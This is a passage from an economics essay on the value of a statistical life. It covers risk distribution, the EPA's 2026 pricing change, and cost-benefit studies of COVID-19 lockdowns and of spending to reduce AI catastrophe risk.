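Hammitt and Treich point out that when nobody knows their own risk, everyone is in the same position, so adding up the payments measures total welfare. In their example, the error is in the calculation with known victims. Broome accepted that a utilitarian could in theory correct the sums for the changing value of money, but he was not a utilitarian and saw no practical way to do so.

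Hammitt and Treich have a good answer to the charge that the VSL is finite only because of ignorance, but their answer does not restore the original justification for the compensation test, which was that nobody need lose. In the lottery, ten people die and nothing can compensate them. A government that goes ahead has to argue that the benefits to everyone else are worth ten deaths, and people's willingness to accept $100 for a small risk does not show that they are.

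The example also helps with Broughel's question about why a life should be worth more when people know whose it is. Hammitt and Treich find that cost-benefit analysis gives no consistent reason to favour known victims. Knowing whom a project would endanger raises the compensation required, but knowing whom it would save lowers the amount people would pay for it. This remains true when people care about each other, if they care about others' finances as well as their safety, because the costs of a rescue then matter to them as much as its benefits.

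Hammitt and Treich suggest that the preference for known victims is largely political. Voters can easily blame an official for the death of a named person, and small, visible groups are often good at lobbying. There may also be a legal duty, as when a mining company could save a trapped miner but refuses to pay for the rescue. Hammitt and Treich warn that people who know who is at risk could release the information, or hurry the decision, to get the result they want. Broome worried about a similar abuse.

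### Whether it matters how deaths are spread

Another objection is that the expected number of deaths leaves out how they are distributed. In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), Ralph Keeney proved that two common attitudes to that distribution are in conflict. One is a preference for sharing danger evenly. The other is catastrophe aversion, a preference for a likelier small accident over a rarer large one with the same expected number of deaths.

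A preference for sharing risk evenly can conflict with an aversion to catastrophes. Suppose that under one plan Ann will certainly die and Bob will certainly live, while under another each has an independent 50 percent chance of dying. Someone who wants to share the risk evenly prefers the second plan, even though both might die. If they judge plans only by the number of deaths, they must also prefer an even gamble between no deaths and two deaths to one certain death. A catastrophe-averse person would prefer the one certain death.

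By the same reasoning, the shared disaster is the best of the three cases for the million people, and the lottery is the worst. This is a strange result for a principle of fairness, since everyone's risk is equal in all three. It comes from looking only at the number of deaths. Tossing a coin to decide whether Ann or Bob dies would also give them equal risks but would never kill both. Keeney and Winkler addressed this in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985) by separating the fairness of people's chances from the fairness of the final outcome, and counting both alongside the number of deaths.

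People's preferences do not settle the matter. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, a 1982 reply to Keeney, reports a survey comparing one certain but unidentified death in a population with independent risks that add up to one expected death. Most respondents were catastrophe-averse. But Rheinberger and Treich's research review found mixed results, with more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. An agency that wanted to follow public opinion would not know whether to raise or lower the value for catastrophes.

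There are better reasons to consider the shared disaster worse. Losing a million people would overwhelm hospitals, wreck a regional economy and leave nobody to look after the victims' affairs, while ten scattered deaths would not. An analyst can count these effects as additional costs without changing the value of each death.

### Adding up well-being instead of payments

*The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction* (Adler, Hammitt and Treich, 2012) compares the VSL with an alternative, the social welfare function, which ranks policies by people's well-being instead of by what they would pay. The utilitarian version adds up everyone's expected utility. Prioritarian versions give extra weight to people who are worse off by applying a function g that rises more slowly as utility increases. An analyst can apply g either to each person's expected utility before the outcome is known or to the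 utility each person ends up with.

The table uses the symbols from the individual model, where s is the chance of survival, U is expected utility, and ua and ud are the utilities of living and dying.

| Method | Value of a small cut in one person's risk | Higher for people already in more danger? |
|---|---|---|
| VSL | (ua − ud) / (s·ua′ + (1 − s)·ud′) | Yes |
| Utilitarian | ua − ud | No |
| Prioritarian, based on prospects | g′(U)·(ua − ud) | Yes |
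| Prioritarian, based on outcomes | g(ua) − g(ud) | No |

The utilitarian version avoids Broome's paradox because it gives the same total whether or not anyone knows the victims' names. Among other drawbacks, it still puts a higher value on the safety of richer people.

None of the four methods distinguishes between the lottery, the independent risks and the shared disaster. Each method calculates a separate value for every person and adds up the results, so the total doesn't depend on whether people die at the same time. An analyst who wants to treat catastrophes as worse must add up well-being within each possible outcome, apply a further function h to that total, and then average across outcomes. Adler and colleagues prove that this produces catastrophe aversion when h flattens as total well-being rises.

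Suppose each survivor counts as 1, each death counts as 0, and h is the square root. With no deaths, the million people score 1,000. The lottery lowers the score by 0.005 and the shared disaster lowers its expected value by 0.01, so the disaster counts as twice as bad. But if the analyst also includes the rest of a country of 330 million people, who are in no danger, the disaster is less than 0.1 percent worse than the lottery. It is hard to see why how bad a disaster is in one city should depend so heavily on the number of people living safely elsewhere.

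Adler and colleagues do not recommend any of these methods, and no method they examine combines catastrophe aversion with a preference for sharing risk evenly. When a risk threatens only part of a population, giving every expected death the same value and counting any wider damage separately seems at least as defensible as the alternatives. Human extinction could still be worse than the sum of the individual deaths.

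### The US environmental agency's change in 2026

Scientific uncertainty about a pollutant resembles the shared disaster, because if scientists are wrong about the danger, they are wrong for everyone exposed. Suppose a rule has an even chance of preventing 20 deaths or none. The expected number of deaths prevented is ten, and the benefit under the standard method is $100 million. The uncertainty makes this result less reliable, but it doesn't justify leaving the deaths out of the calculation.

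In January 2026, however, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles (PM2.5). It announced the change in EPA (2026), the economic analysis of a new rule on pollution from gas turbines. The agency said its past estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". It had often published single figures instead of ranges, although scientists are unsure how much harm the pollutants do at low concentrations, an uncertainty that matters more as the air gets cleaner.

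The agency was especially critical of its "benefit-per-ton" shortcut, which applies a national average value to each ton of pollution avoided. The effect of a ton depends on the weather, local chemistry and how many people live downwind. The agency said it would continue to report emissions and resume putting a money value on the benefits once it was confident enough in its models. It is also considering whether to treat benefits differently in places that already meet the national air quality standards.

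These are real weaknesses, but most of them call for wider ranges and better models. The turbine analysis gave a range for savings, $53 million to $106 million, because it was unclear whether companies would build two or four large, efficient turbines every five years. It could have given a range for health effects too, although that range might have included zero. It estimated that the rule could cut emissions of nitrogen oxides by about 765 tons in total by 2032 or raise them by about 220 tons.

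The change matters far more for larger rules, since most of the monetary benefits of the agency's air rules have come from prevented deaths. The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) reports that under President Biden the agency estimated that each dollar spent on reducing fine particles brought up to $77 in health benefits. Richard Revesz, who oversaw federal regulation in Biden's White House, told the newspaper that the new approach would make it impossible to justify any rule that protects public health. A letter to the agency's head, Lee Zeldin, posted on the website of the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026), calls the policy "irrational" because the benefits are certainly not zero, even if their size is uncertain.

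The agency replies that declining to price health effects is not the same as ignoring them, and officials can indeed weigh benefits that have no money value. But when the costs are in dollars and the health effects appear only as tons of pollution, the figures alone can't show whether a rule is worthwhile. In the Resources for the Future analysis, the health benefits lost by repealing the power plant standards are more than double the agency's estimate of the savings, so leaving them out reverses the result.

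The law firm Bracewell (2026) notes a different, long-standing complaint from some businesses, that the agency gave too much weight to fine particles when it set limits on other pollutants, such as mercury. A prevented death is worth the same whichever pollutant a rule is meant to control, so the complaint doesn't justify leaving out deaths prevented by reducing fine particles. But it does justify checking whether a rule aimed directly at fine particles would prevent the same deaths at lower cost.

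The agency describes the change as temporary. A spokesperson said it was not monetizing the effects "at this time", according to the Washington Examiner's *EPA denies report it is abandoning measurement of deadliest regulated pollutants*. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Crafting New Way to Tally Health Benefit Costs, Zeldin Says* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Zeldin told members of Congress the agency was working on a new figure and wanted its science advisers to support it.

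## Cost-benefit analyses of the COVID-19 lockdowns

In March 2020, epidemiologists at Imperial College London forecast that an uncontrolled epidemic could kill up to 2.2 million Americans. At $10 million per expected death, preventing all of those deaths would be worth $22 trillion, about a year of US GDP. Until then, agencies had mostly used the VSL to judge rules that lowered each person's risk by a tiny amount. The pandemic was the VSL's first large test on a danger to a whole population, and the policy being judged closed much of the economy.

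The forecast implied an average risk of death of 7 in 1,000, seven times the largest change in risk for which EPA economists consider the VSL suitable. Older people faced a much larger risk. Hammitt puts it at 2 in 100 if all the deaths had been among people aged 65 and over, but he assumes that this age group had about 100 million people. Census figures in *Do the Benefits of COVID-19 Policies Exceed the Costs?* (Robinson, Sullivan and Shogren, 2020) show 54 million, which makes the risk about 4 in 100.

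### The early American estimates

In *Does Social Distancing Matter?*, Greenstone and Nigam (2020) used death projections from the Imperial College model to estimate that three or four months of moderate distancing would save 1.7 million American lives by October 2020, 630,000 of them by keeping intensive care units from overflowing. Their VSL varied with age and averaged about $4.5 million over the deaths avoided, giving a benefit of about $8 trillion, or $60,000 per household. The Becker Friedman Institute, which published the paper, says this is probably too low because it leaves out non-fatal illness. Greenstone and Nigam did not estimate the costs of distancing, so their figure shows how much it could cost and still be worthwhile, but not whether the benefits exceeded the costs.

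*The Benefits and Costs of Using Social Distancing to Flatten the Curve* (Thunström, Newbold and colleagues, 2020) estimates that distancing has a net benefit of about $5.2 trillion. In its model, each infected person at first infects 2.4 others, and distancing cuts contacts by 38 percent. The virus kills 0.5 percent of those infected while hospitals can cope, and 1.5 percent of any cases beyond 36 million at one time. Distancing reduces deaths from 2.18 million to 0.94 million. At $10 million each, the 1.24 million deaths avoided are worth $12.4 trillion, compared with $7.2 trillion in lost output.

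The benefits depend heavily on whether hospitals are assumed to run out of room. If they could have treated everyone, distancing would have prevented only about 0.5 million deaths in this model, a benefit of $5 trillion, which is less than the cost. European estimates are just as sensitive. In *Reducing the basic reproduction number of COVID-19*, the benefits of lockdown in Spain rise from 14 percent of annual output to 70 percent if hospitals run out of room.

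The costs depend on how long the economic damage lasts. Thunström and colleagues used a Goldman Sachs forecast that output would fall by 6.2 percent in 2020 with distancing, and assumed a fall of 2 percent without it. That difference accounts for only about $0.9 trillion of the cost. The other $6 trillion or so comes from assuming that output never fully catches up, and adding up the shortfall over 30 years. If the economy recovers faster without distancing than with it, the net benefit drops to $2.1 trillion.

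Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020), in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, asked what share of one year's consumption it would be worth giving up to avoid all the deaths. Their first approximation is

α = δ × v × L

where δ is the rise in the death rate, L is how many more years the average victim would have lived, and v is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. They set v at 6 because EPA's $7.4 million, spread over 40 years, is $185,000 a year, about six times what the average American consumed. With a death rate of 0.81 percent and 14.5 years lost per victim, α is 70.5 percent.

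This share is too high because each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last. Hall and colleagues corrected for this by assuming a relative risk aversion of 2, which changes the share to α / (1 + α), or 41 percent of a year's consumption, about $6.1 trillion. They assumed 2.7 million deaths, so the correction lowers the value per death from about $3.9 million to $2.3 million. With a lower death rate of 0.44 percent, the corrected share is 28 percent.

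*The benefits of coronavirus suppression* (Broughel and Kotrous, 2021) covers the first wave, from March to 1 August 2020, when about 161,000 American adults died of COVID-19. The Imperial College model predicted 1.1 million to 1.2 million deaths if the sick, their households and people at high risk took precautions but everyone else carried on as usual. Broughel and Kotrous credited state orders with preventing the difference, 0.94 million to 1.04 million deaths. They estimated that the orders cost $214 billion to $332 billion, based on 42 to 65 days at $5.1 billion a day.

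In their main estimate, Broughel and Kotrous value each prevented death at $338,000 of production, including unpaid work at home, rather than at the VSL. Adding savings from avoided illness and hospital care puts total benefits between $633 billion and $765 billion, well above the costs. With a VSL of $11.3 million, the prevented deaths alone are worth $10.6 trillion to $11.9 trillion. Broughel and Kotrous warn against simply subtracting their costs from that figure, because those costs leave out losses such as missed time with family and friends.

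| Study | Deaths avoided | Value per death | Mortality benefit | Cost | Comparison case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenstone and Nigam | 1.7 million | About $4.5 million | $8 trillion | Not estimated | No distancing policy |
| Thunström and colleagues | 1.24 million | $10 million | $12.4 trillion | $7.2 trillion | No distancing |
| Hall and colleagues | 2.7 million (all deaths) | About $2.3 million | $6.1 trillion | Not estimated | No measures against the virus |
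| Broughel and Kotrous, using VSL | 0.94 to 1.04 million | $11.3 million | $10.6 to $11.9 trillion | $0.21 to $0.33 trillion | Private caution only |

The cost estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, far more than the death tolls or the values per death. Thunström and colleagues count 30 years of lower output, while Broughel and Kotrous count only the weeks when the orders were in force. The second approach is probably more accurate for the first wave, since American output fell by only about 3.5 percent in 2020, but it assumes that the orders did no lasting damage. In December 2020, Thunström and Newbold wrote in *Is physical distancing worth it, given its tremendous costs to the economy?* that the full net benefits were still largely unknown, partly because the effects of school closures on children were not yet known.

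### A flat value and an age-adjusted value

About 81 percent of Americans who died of COVID-19 by the end of May 2020 were 65 or older. Robinson and colleagues tested how much this age distribution matters. They converted the US health department's central value of a statistical life, $10.63 million in 2019 dollars, to $455,484 per discounted year of life. The table shows how applying a constant value per year produces an average value for the people who died.

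| Age | Share of COVID-19 deaths | Value per death | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 55 | 7 percent | About $9.8 million | $0.72 million |
| 55 to 64 | 12 percent | $7.54 million | $0.90 million |
| 65 to 74 | 21 percent | $5.68 million | $1.18 million |
| 75 to 84 | 27 percent | $3.72 million | $1.00 million |
| 85 and over | 33 percent | $2.03 million | $0.67 million |
| All ages | 100 percent | | $4.47 million |

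They then applied this average, a flat value, and a value that peaks in middle age to the analysis by Thunström and colleagues, which estimated 1.24 million deaths avoided and a cost of $7.2 trillion.

| Method | Average value per death | Benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same value at every age | $10.63 million | $13.16 trillion | $6.0 trillion |
| Value peaks in middle age | $8.31 million | $10.30 trillion | $3.1 trillion |
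| Constant value per life year | $4.47 million | $5.54 trillion | −$1.7 trillion |

The conclusion changes because the average crosses the break-even value of about $5.85 million. The middle row is less certain than it looks because its wage data stop at age 62, and Robinson and colleagues assumed that the value stays level after that. Another version of the same wage study gives an average of $4.18 million, which also reverses the conclusion.

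Krupnick's review of surveys suggests a smaller reduction for age. Some surveys found none, and the rest typically found that the value of a statistical life falls by 20 to 35 percent after age 65. Applied to these deaths, a reduction of that size lowers the average value from $10.63 million to between $7.6 million and $8.9 million, so the estimated benefits of distancing still exceed its costs when age is the only adjustment.

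The age-adjusted figure also understates the total benefit because it leaves out illness. Viscusi (2023), in *The global COVID-19 mortality cost report card*, says that adjusting for age would cut the cost of American deaths by about half, but that the cost of non-fatal illness could be at least as large as that reduction.

### The correction for large risks

A flat VSL can give absurd totals when the risk is large. Robinson and colleagues applied one to a model in which a uniform lockdown would save 8.7 million American lives. The benefit came to $92 trillion, which is more than four times the country's annual output and more than Americans could have paid for a year's protection.

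How far the value should fall depends on who pays. Someone with $60,000 can't pay more than that to remove a 4 in 100 risk, so they can pay at most $1.5 million per expected death prevented. If the whole population shares the risk and the cost equally, the average risk is 7 in 1,000, and Hammitt's formula gives about $5.9 million. In practice, older people bore most of the risk while everyone shared the cost.

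Hall and colleagues handle this by assuming that everyone gives up the same share of consumption. For the 1.24 million deaths avoided in the analysis by Thunström and colleagues, their method gives a benefit of about $3.6 trillion if people bear the whole loss in one year. If people can spread the loss over many years, the correction for the size of the risk almost disappears and the benefit is about $4.8 trillion. Both figures are below the $7.2 trillion cost, but the method also assumes a constant value per life year. Because the $4.8 trillion figure includes almost no correction for the size of the risk, that assumption alone is enough to reverse the verdict.

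In *Physical distancing versus testing with self-isolation for controlling an emerging epidemic*, Newbold, Ashworth and colleagues (2023), who included several members of the Thunström group, looked for the policy with the highest net benefit instead of evaluating a fixed one. They isolated the effect of large risks by comparing a constant VSL with one that declines as the risk reduction grows. With the constant VSL, the best distancing policy lasts 11 months, prevents almost all the deaths and has a net benefit of 45 percent of a year's output. With the declining VSL, the best policy lasts under five months, prevents 23 percent of the deaths and has a net benefit of 10 percent of a year's output.

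A much milder form of distancing therefore remains worthwhile in their model. Regular testing with self-isolation does better under both assumptions, with a net benefit of 25 percent of output when the value declines. An analysis that only compares a lockdown with doing nothing can't show that another policy does better.

Lost income also lowers the VSL, but Hammitt shows that a temporary loss lowers it less, because most of the benefit of surviving this year comes in later years, when income will have recovered. Applying the usual income elasticity to a few months of lost income will therefore lower the VSL too much.

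### What people would have done without orders

Many people stayed at home before any government told them to. *Are We Better-Off?*, an assessment of the Australian lockdown, warns that comparing lockdown with doing nothing significantly inflates its benefits, because people change their behaviour as their risk of infection rises.

Voluntary caution also costs money, so a fair comparison subtracts its effects from both the benefits and the costs of lockdown. Suppose that caution alone would have prevented half the deaths in the Thunström analysis and caused half the lost output. The orders' benefit would then still exceed their cost, at $6.2 trillion against $3.6 trillion. But if caution would have prevented three-quarters of the deaths and still caused only half the lost output, the benefit would be $3.1 trillion, which is less than the cost.

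Broughel and Kotrous allow for voluntary caution on both sides, but the amount is an assumption. In the Imperial College scenario they use, governments order older people to keep their distance, and they think it reasonable that older people would have done so anyway. They also assume that most other people would not have changed their behavior while more than a million Americans died, which is hard to believe. The orders probably prevented far fewer deaths than they estimate.

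Even so, the orders might have been worthwhile. At $11.3 million per death, they needed to prevent only 19,000 to 29,000 deaths to cover their estimated cost, or about 2 to 3 percent of the deaths they were claimed to have prevented. At the age-adjusted $4.47 million, they needed to prevent 48,000 to 74,000. At $338,000, the value of production, they needed to prevent 630,000 to 980,000, not counting savings on illness. So if voluntary caution would have prevented nine-tenths of the deaths credited to the orders, their benefits would still exceed the estimated cost at either VSL, but not at the value of production. This holds only for the low estimate of the cost, which leaves out lost schooling and social contact.

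The choice of end date matters too. By January 2023, COVID-19 had killed 1.12 million Americans, according to the figures Viscusi uses, about as many as would have died by August 2020 in the Imperial College scenario. The orders may still have saved lives, because a worse first wave could also have led to more deaths later. But some of the people counted as saved by August 2020 later died of the disease, so they gained months of life instead of years.

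### British analyses that found costs above benefits

The best-known British critique, Miles's *Stay at home, protect the National Health Service, save lives*, compared estimates of lost output with the years of life that the British lockdown might have saved. It valued each quality-adjusted life year (QALY) at £30,000, the guideline that the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence uses to decide which treatments the health service should fund. By this standard, the lockdown from March to June 2020 cost more than it was worth. Continuing it would have made sense only if a QALY were valued at £220,000 or more in the best case, and £3.7 million or more in the worst.

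The argument for using the guideline is consistency. A health service that refuses to pay £50,000 for a drug that would give a patient one more healthy year can't easily justify spending £220,000 to gain a year through lockdown. The critics could also point out that their cost estimates left out cancelled cancer treatment, disrupted schooling and any output lost after 2020.

But the guideline reflects what a health service with a limited budget can afford, not what people would pay for safety. The British workplace value of £2.26 million per death, spread over 40 years, is about £57,000 a year without discounting and £98,000 at a 3 percent discount rate. The American figure of $455,484, roughly £360,000, is higher still. Even in the best case, continuing the lockdown would fail at the British safety values, though it would pass at the American value. Much of the apparent disagreement between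 British and American economists came from these official values, which already differed before the pandemic.

Kent (2020) objects in *Counting the costs of COVID-19* that Miles neglected the value of future treatments. Someone who avoids infection in the spring may still catch the virus in the winter, when doctors may have better drugs. This is a good reason to value delay, but only if the delay lasts until better treatments or a vaccine arrive. In the model by Newbold and colleagues, a programme that tests everyone daily and stops after 250 days makes a large net loss, because the epidemic resumes before the vaccine is ready.

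*Exploratory comparison of Healthcare costs and benefits of the UK's Covid-19 response* finds costs and benefits closer to each other. It estimates that the British response saved 3.17 million QALYs and £33 billion in healthcare. At £20,000 per QALY, these benefits are worth £1,416 per person. Output fell by £3,075 per person, which is £1,455 more than it might have fallen under minimal restrictions, based on Sweden's experience. At £30,000 per QALY, the benefit rises to about £1,900 per person, which is more than the additional loss of £1,455 but still well below the total loss. Each QALY would have to be valued at about £55,000 for the benefit to cover the total loss. The estimate of QALYs saved is very uncertain, ranging from 0.32 million to 3.65 million.

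The same comparison gives critics of strict lockdowns some support. Germany and Spain had larger health benefits per person than Britain and lost less output, as did Sweden in most scenarios. Countries with more testing and mask wearing seemed to do better than those with the strictest rules.

Robert Rowthorn, another British economist, concluded against lockdown using a value per death. According to *Economic evaluation of strategies against coronavirus*, a review of such studies, a ten-week lockdown was the best choice in his model only if preventing a COVID-19 death was worth more than £10 million. That is over four times the British workplace value, before any adjustment for age.

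These analyses make a serious case against long lockdowns in Britain, especially after infections had fallen in the summer of 2020. They are weaker evidence against the first weeks of lockdown, when delaying infections could keep hospitals from overflowing and nobody knew how soon a vaccine would come.

### What countries spent and what was worth spending

Thunström and colleagues describe their break-even value, an average of $5.85 million per life saved, as the amount the country was in effect spending. This figure is the estimated cost divided by the estimated number of deaths avoided, so it does not depend on how much Americans were willing to pay for safety. The costs and deaths in Broughel and Kotrous's analysis give only about $0.2 million to $0.35 million per death for American lockdowns in the same year.

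A policy's cost per death prevented does not measure willingness to pay. If it did, a lockdown that saved nobody would imply an infinite value of life. Israel is the clearest example. *Vaccinations versus Lockdowns to Prevent COVID-19 Mortality* puts the cost of the country's lockdowns at $3.1 million to $10.6 million per death prevented. The first lockdown prevented 1,022 deaths and cost about twice as much as the second, which prevented 1,970. The main vaccination campaign cost about $61,000 per death prevented. The cost per death fell because the policies became more effective or cheaper, not because Israelis valued their lives less.

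Lost output is a poor guide to willingness to pay for other reasons too. Some output would have been lost without any lockdown orders. Governments chose the restrictions without knowing what they would cost or how many people they would save. Most of the workers who lost income were younger than most of the people in danger, so they were largely paying for other people's safety. Output also leaves out much of what people gave up, such as seeing their families.

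A government's decision gives at most a lower limit on the value it placed on safety. If officials expected to prevent 1.24 million deaths at a cost of $7.2 trillion and went ahead for that reason alone, they acted as if preventing each death was worth at least $5.8 million. They might have gone ahead even at twice the cost. The inference fails if they expected a much shorter recession or mainly wanted to protect hospitals.

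Estimates of what was worth spending have different weaknesses. Hall and colleagues' figure of 41 percent of a year's consumption is the most that would be worth giving up for a policy that prevented every death, and no such policy existed. They calculated it by extending the EPA's value for small risks to a death rate of 8 in 1,000, with an assumption about how quickly the pain of lost consumption grows, rather than by observing what Americans would agree to give up. Viscusi values all American COVID-19 deaths up to January 2023 at $12.7 trillion, but says this does not mean that the government would have spent that much on a single policy to prevent them.

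American output fell by a little under $800 billion in 2020, much less than either figure. That doesn't show whether Americans would have agreed to pay more, or to give up as much as 41 percent of their consumption. Anyone who uses the pandemic as a benchmark for spending on other dangers, including those from AI, has to choose between the lost output and Americans' willingness to pay, though nobody agreed to the first in advance or measured the second.

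## What these values imply for spending on AI catastrophe risk

An agency values a rule on air pollution by multiplying the number of deaths it is expected to prevent by the VSL, and anyone can do the same calculation for the chance that advanced AI kills everyone. For the United States, with about 340 million people, a 1 percent chance that everyone dies means 3.4 million expected deaths. At $10 million each, those deaths are valued at $34 trillion. That is $100,000 per person, or more than the country produces in a year.

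People could not pay this much, because the total prices a large risk at the rate for small ones. But nobody is offering to remove the whole risk. Governments have to decide about programmes that cost far less and remove only a sliver of the danger, and for those the useful figure is the break-even point:

break-even cut in risk = cost / (VSL × population)

At a VSL of $10 million, a $100 billion programme, about a third of one percent of annual output, breaks even if it prevents 10,000 expected deaths. For each of 340 million Americans, that means paying about $294 to cut the risk of death by about 1 in 34,000, enough to lower a 1 percent risk to 0.997 percent. Wage studies cover changes in risk of this size, so the usual objection to using the VSL for large risks does not apply. The break-even cut is the same whether the starting risk is 1 percent or 10 percent. This calculation does not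 show whether $100 billion would achieve such a cut.

The WHO team's values can be used to extend the calculation to the whole world. Pega and colleagues put the average VSL at Int$3.76 million for a population of 8.12 billion, so removing a 1 percent risk of death for everyone is worth about Int$305 trillion. That is about a year and a half of world income, which their figures imply is roughly Int$195 trillion a year. The ratio is the same for every country because each country's VSL is 156 times its annual income per head.

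| Cost of programme | Break-even cut, counting only Americans | Break-even cut, counting everyone |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 3.4 million | 1 in 30.5 million |
| $10 billion | 1 in 340,000 | 1 in 3.05 million |
| $100 billion | 1 in 34,000 | 1 in 305,000 |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 30,500 |

### An argument that leaves out future generations

Longtermists, people particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well, often argue that extinction would be terrible because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, think a democratic government should not rely on this argument, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for minuscule reductions in risk. They argue ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more than governments now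 do, even if future generations count for nothing.

Shulman and Thornley begin with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of risk over the next century: 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these come to about 17 percent a century, or 1.85 percent a decade if the risk is steady. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a world population of less than 9 billion. An average American's chance of dying in one this decade is then at least 5/9 of 1.85 percent, or about 1 percent, which is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

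They then list measures that would cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years, and expect these to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points, which would prevent 181,500 expected deaths across 330 million people. At $7 million each, the bottom of the transport department's range for 2021, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it over ten years at 7 percent leaves $646 billion. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who were alive in 2025, and their share of the benefit, $517 billion, is more than the cost.

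Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5-percentage-point cut in the risk is more likely. At a VSL of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefit of that cut is about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

The low VSL and the high discount rate both work against their conclusion, which makes the argument more persuasive. The 0.1-point reduction in risk is harder to assess. To make it plausible, they ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This illustrates the claim but isn't evidence for it. The measures would break even if they reduced the risk by about 0.06 points, or roughly 3 percent of the decade's risk, which seems a modest requirement if the risk is as high as Ord thinks.

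Of the $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise, about $300 billion is for pandemic measures such as vaccines, protective equipment and a network to look for new pathogens in wastewater. They can defend this part without forecasting an unprecedented event. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures would cost per year.

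AI safety and governance account for up to $10 billion, and no past disaster provides a similar check on that spending. On Shulman and Thornley's most cautious assumptions, it would have to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000 to justify its cost. That is a small reduction, and the money would make a large difference in a field that had very little funding. Shulman and Thornley put spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year, and *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a figure of around $50 million for 2020.

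Ord's estimate for AI could be too high for this purpose because it covers any catastrophe that permanently destroys humanity's potential. That might include an AI takeover that left most people alive, whereas Shulman and Thornley count only catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. The estimate could also be too low, since Ord assumed only an even chance of human-level AI by 2120. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek report in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* that leading laboratories and researchers now think it may arrive within the coming decade. If it does, more of the century's risk falls in the next few years than if the risk were spread evenly.

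The result depends on the value chosen, as it did for lockdowns. Shulman and Thornley calculate that at $100,000 per quality-adjusted life year, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth about $412 billion, just enough to cover the cost. At $50,000, a threshold American researchers often use for medical treatments, it would be worth only about half the cost. Shulman and Thornley regard that threshold as out of date, and think many of the individual measures would be worth their cost even at $50,000.

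They also claim that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk of extinction almost as much as a longtermist one, because most of the best measures for protecting future generations already pass a cost-benefit test and each extra measure achieves less than the one before. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10 percent chance of spreading and then a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer research would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Whichever measure comes first removes half a percentage point of risk, and the other then removes only a quarter of a point.

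The main exception is refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, since these would save hardly anyone alive today. Shulman and Thornley would fund them only as far as citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future people. An average of $5 from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley would not have the government fund a project because it costs less per life than a road-safety scheme if longtermists reached that figure by counting future lives, since most citizens never agreed to pay for safety on that basis.

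### Values based on a forecasting tournament

Ord's estimates are one person's judgement. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) collected forecasts in 2022 from more than 200 people, who spent four months on questions about catastrophe and extinction. Its experts on particular risks and its "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, disagreed sharply about AI.

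| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters, by 2050 | Experts, by 2050 | Superforecasters, by 2100 | Experts, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 percent of people die within five years | 0.73% | 5% | 2.13% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | 0.03% | 1.1% | 0.38% | 3% |

*How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* applies Shulman and Thornley's method to superforecasters' numbers from the XPT, a forecasting tournament. It uses a VSL of $7 million and a discount rate of 3 percent. On these assumptions, removing one-hundredth of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is worth $8.4 billion to the United States, or about $300 million a year from 2022. Removing one-hundredth of the risk of extinction is worth $3.4 billion. If the US valued everyone in the world as it values Americans, the figures would be $217 billion and $89 billion. The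 author, who had worked on the tournament's data, had not checked the calculations and describes the post as a personal view, but the American figures follow from the inputs.

These estimates are far below what simple multiplication gives. At $10 million per expected death, removing one-hundredth of a 1 percent risk of extinction is worth $340 billion, a hundred times the $3.4 billion estimate. Most of the difference comes from the superforecasters' probability, which is 33 times lower than 1 percent. The lower VSL and 28 years of discounting explain the rest. Using the experts' probability of 1.1 percent instead raises the estimate to about $125 billion. The two groups' forecasts differ far more than the official estimates of the VSL do.

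The values for catastrophe are also too low, as the author points out, because they assume that a catastrophe kills exactly 10 percent of people. This gives an impossible result for the risks through 2100. Removing one-hundredth of the extinction risk is worth $10.5 billion, but removing one-hundredth of the catastrophe risk is worth only $5.9 billion, even though every extinction is also a catastrophe.

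The post concludes that even low forecasts justify high spending if there are effective ways to reduce the risk, and its author thinks there probably are. The superforecasters' numbers for AI, though, would support a research programme of a few billion dollars, not spending large enough to measure as a share of GDP. That is modest by the standards of federal spending.

### Jones's model of how much to spend

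A break-even test shows whether one programme is worthwhile, but not how much to spend in total. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who also worked on the COVID-19 estimate by Hall and colleagues, looks for the best total in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). His benchmark is the pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP when faced with a death rate of about 0.3 percent. He assumes AI will be developed, whereas in a 2024 model he asked how much risk would be worth taking to have it.

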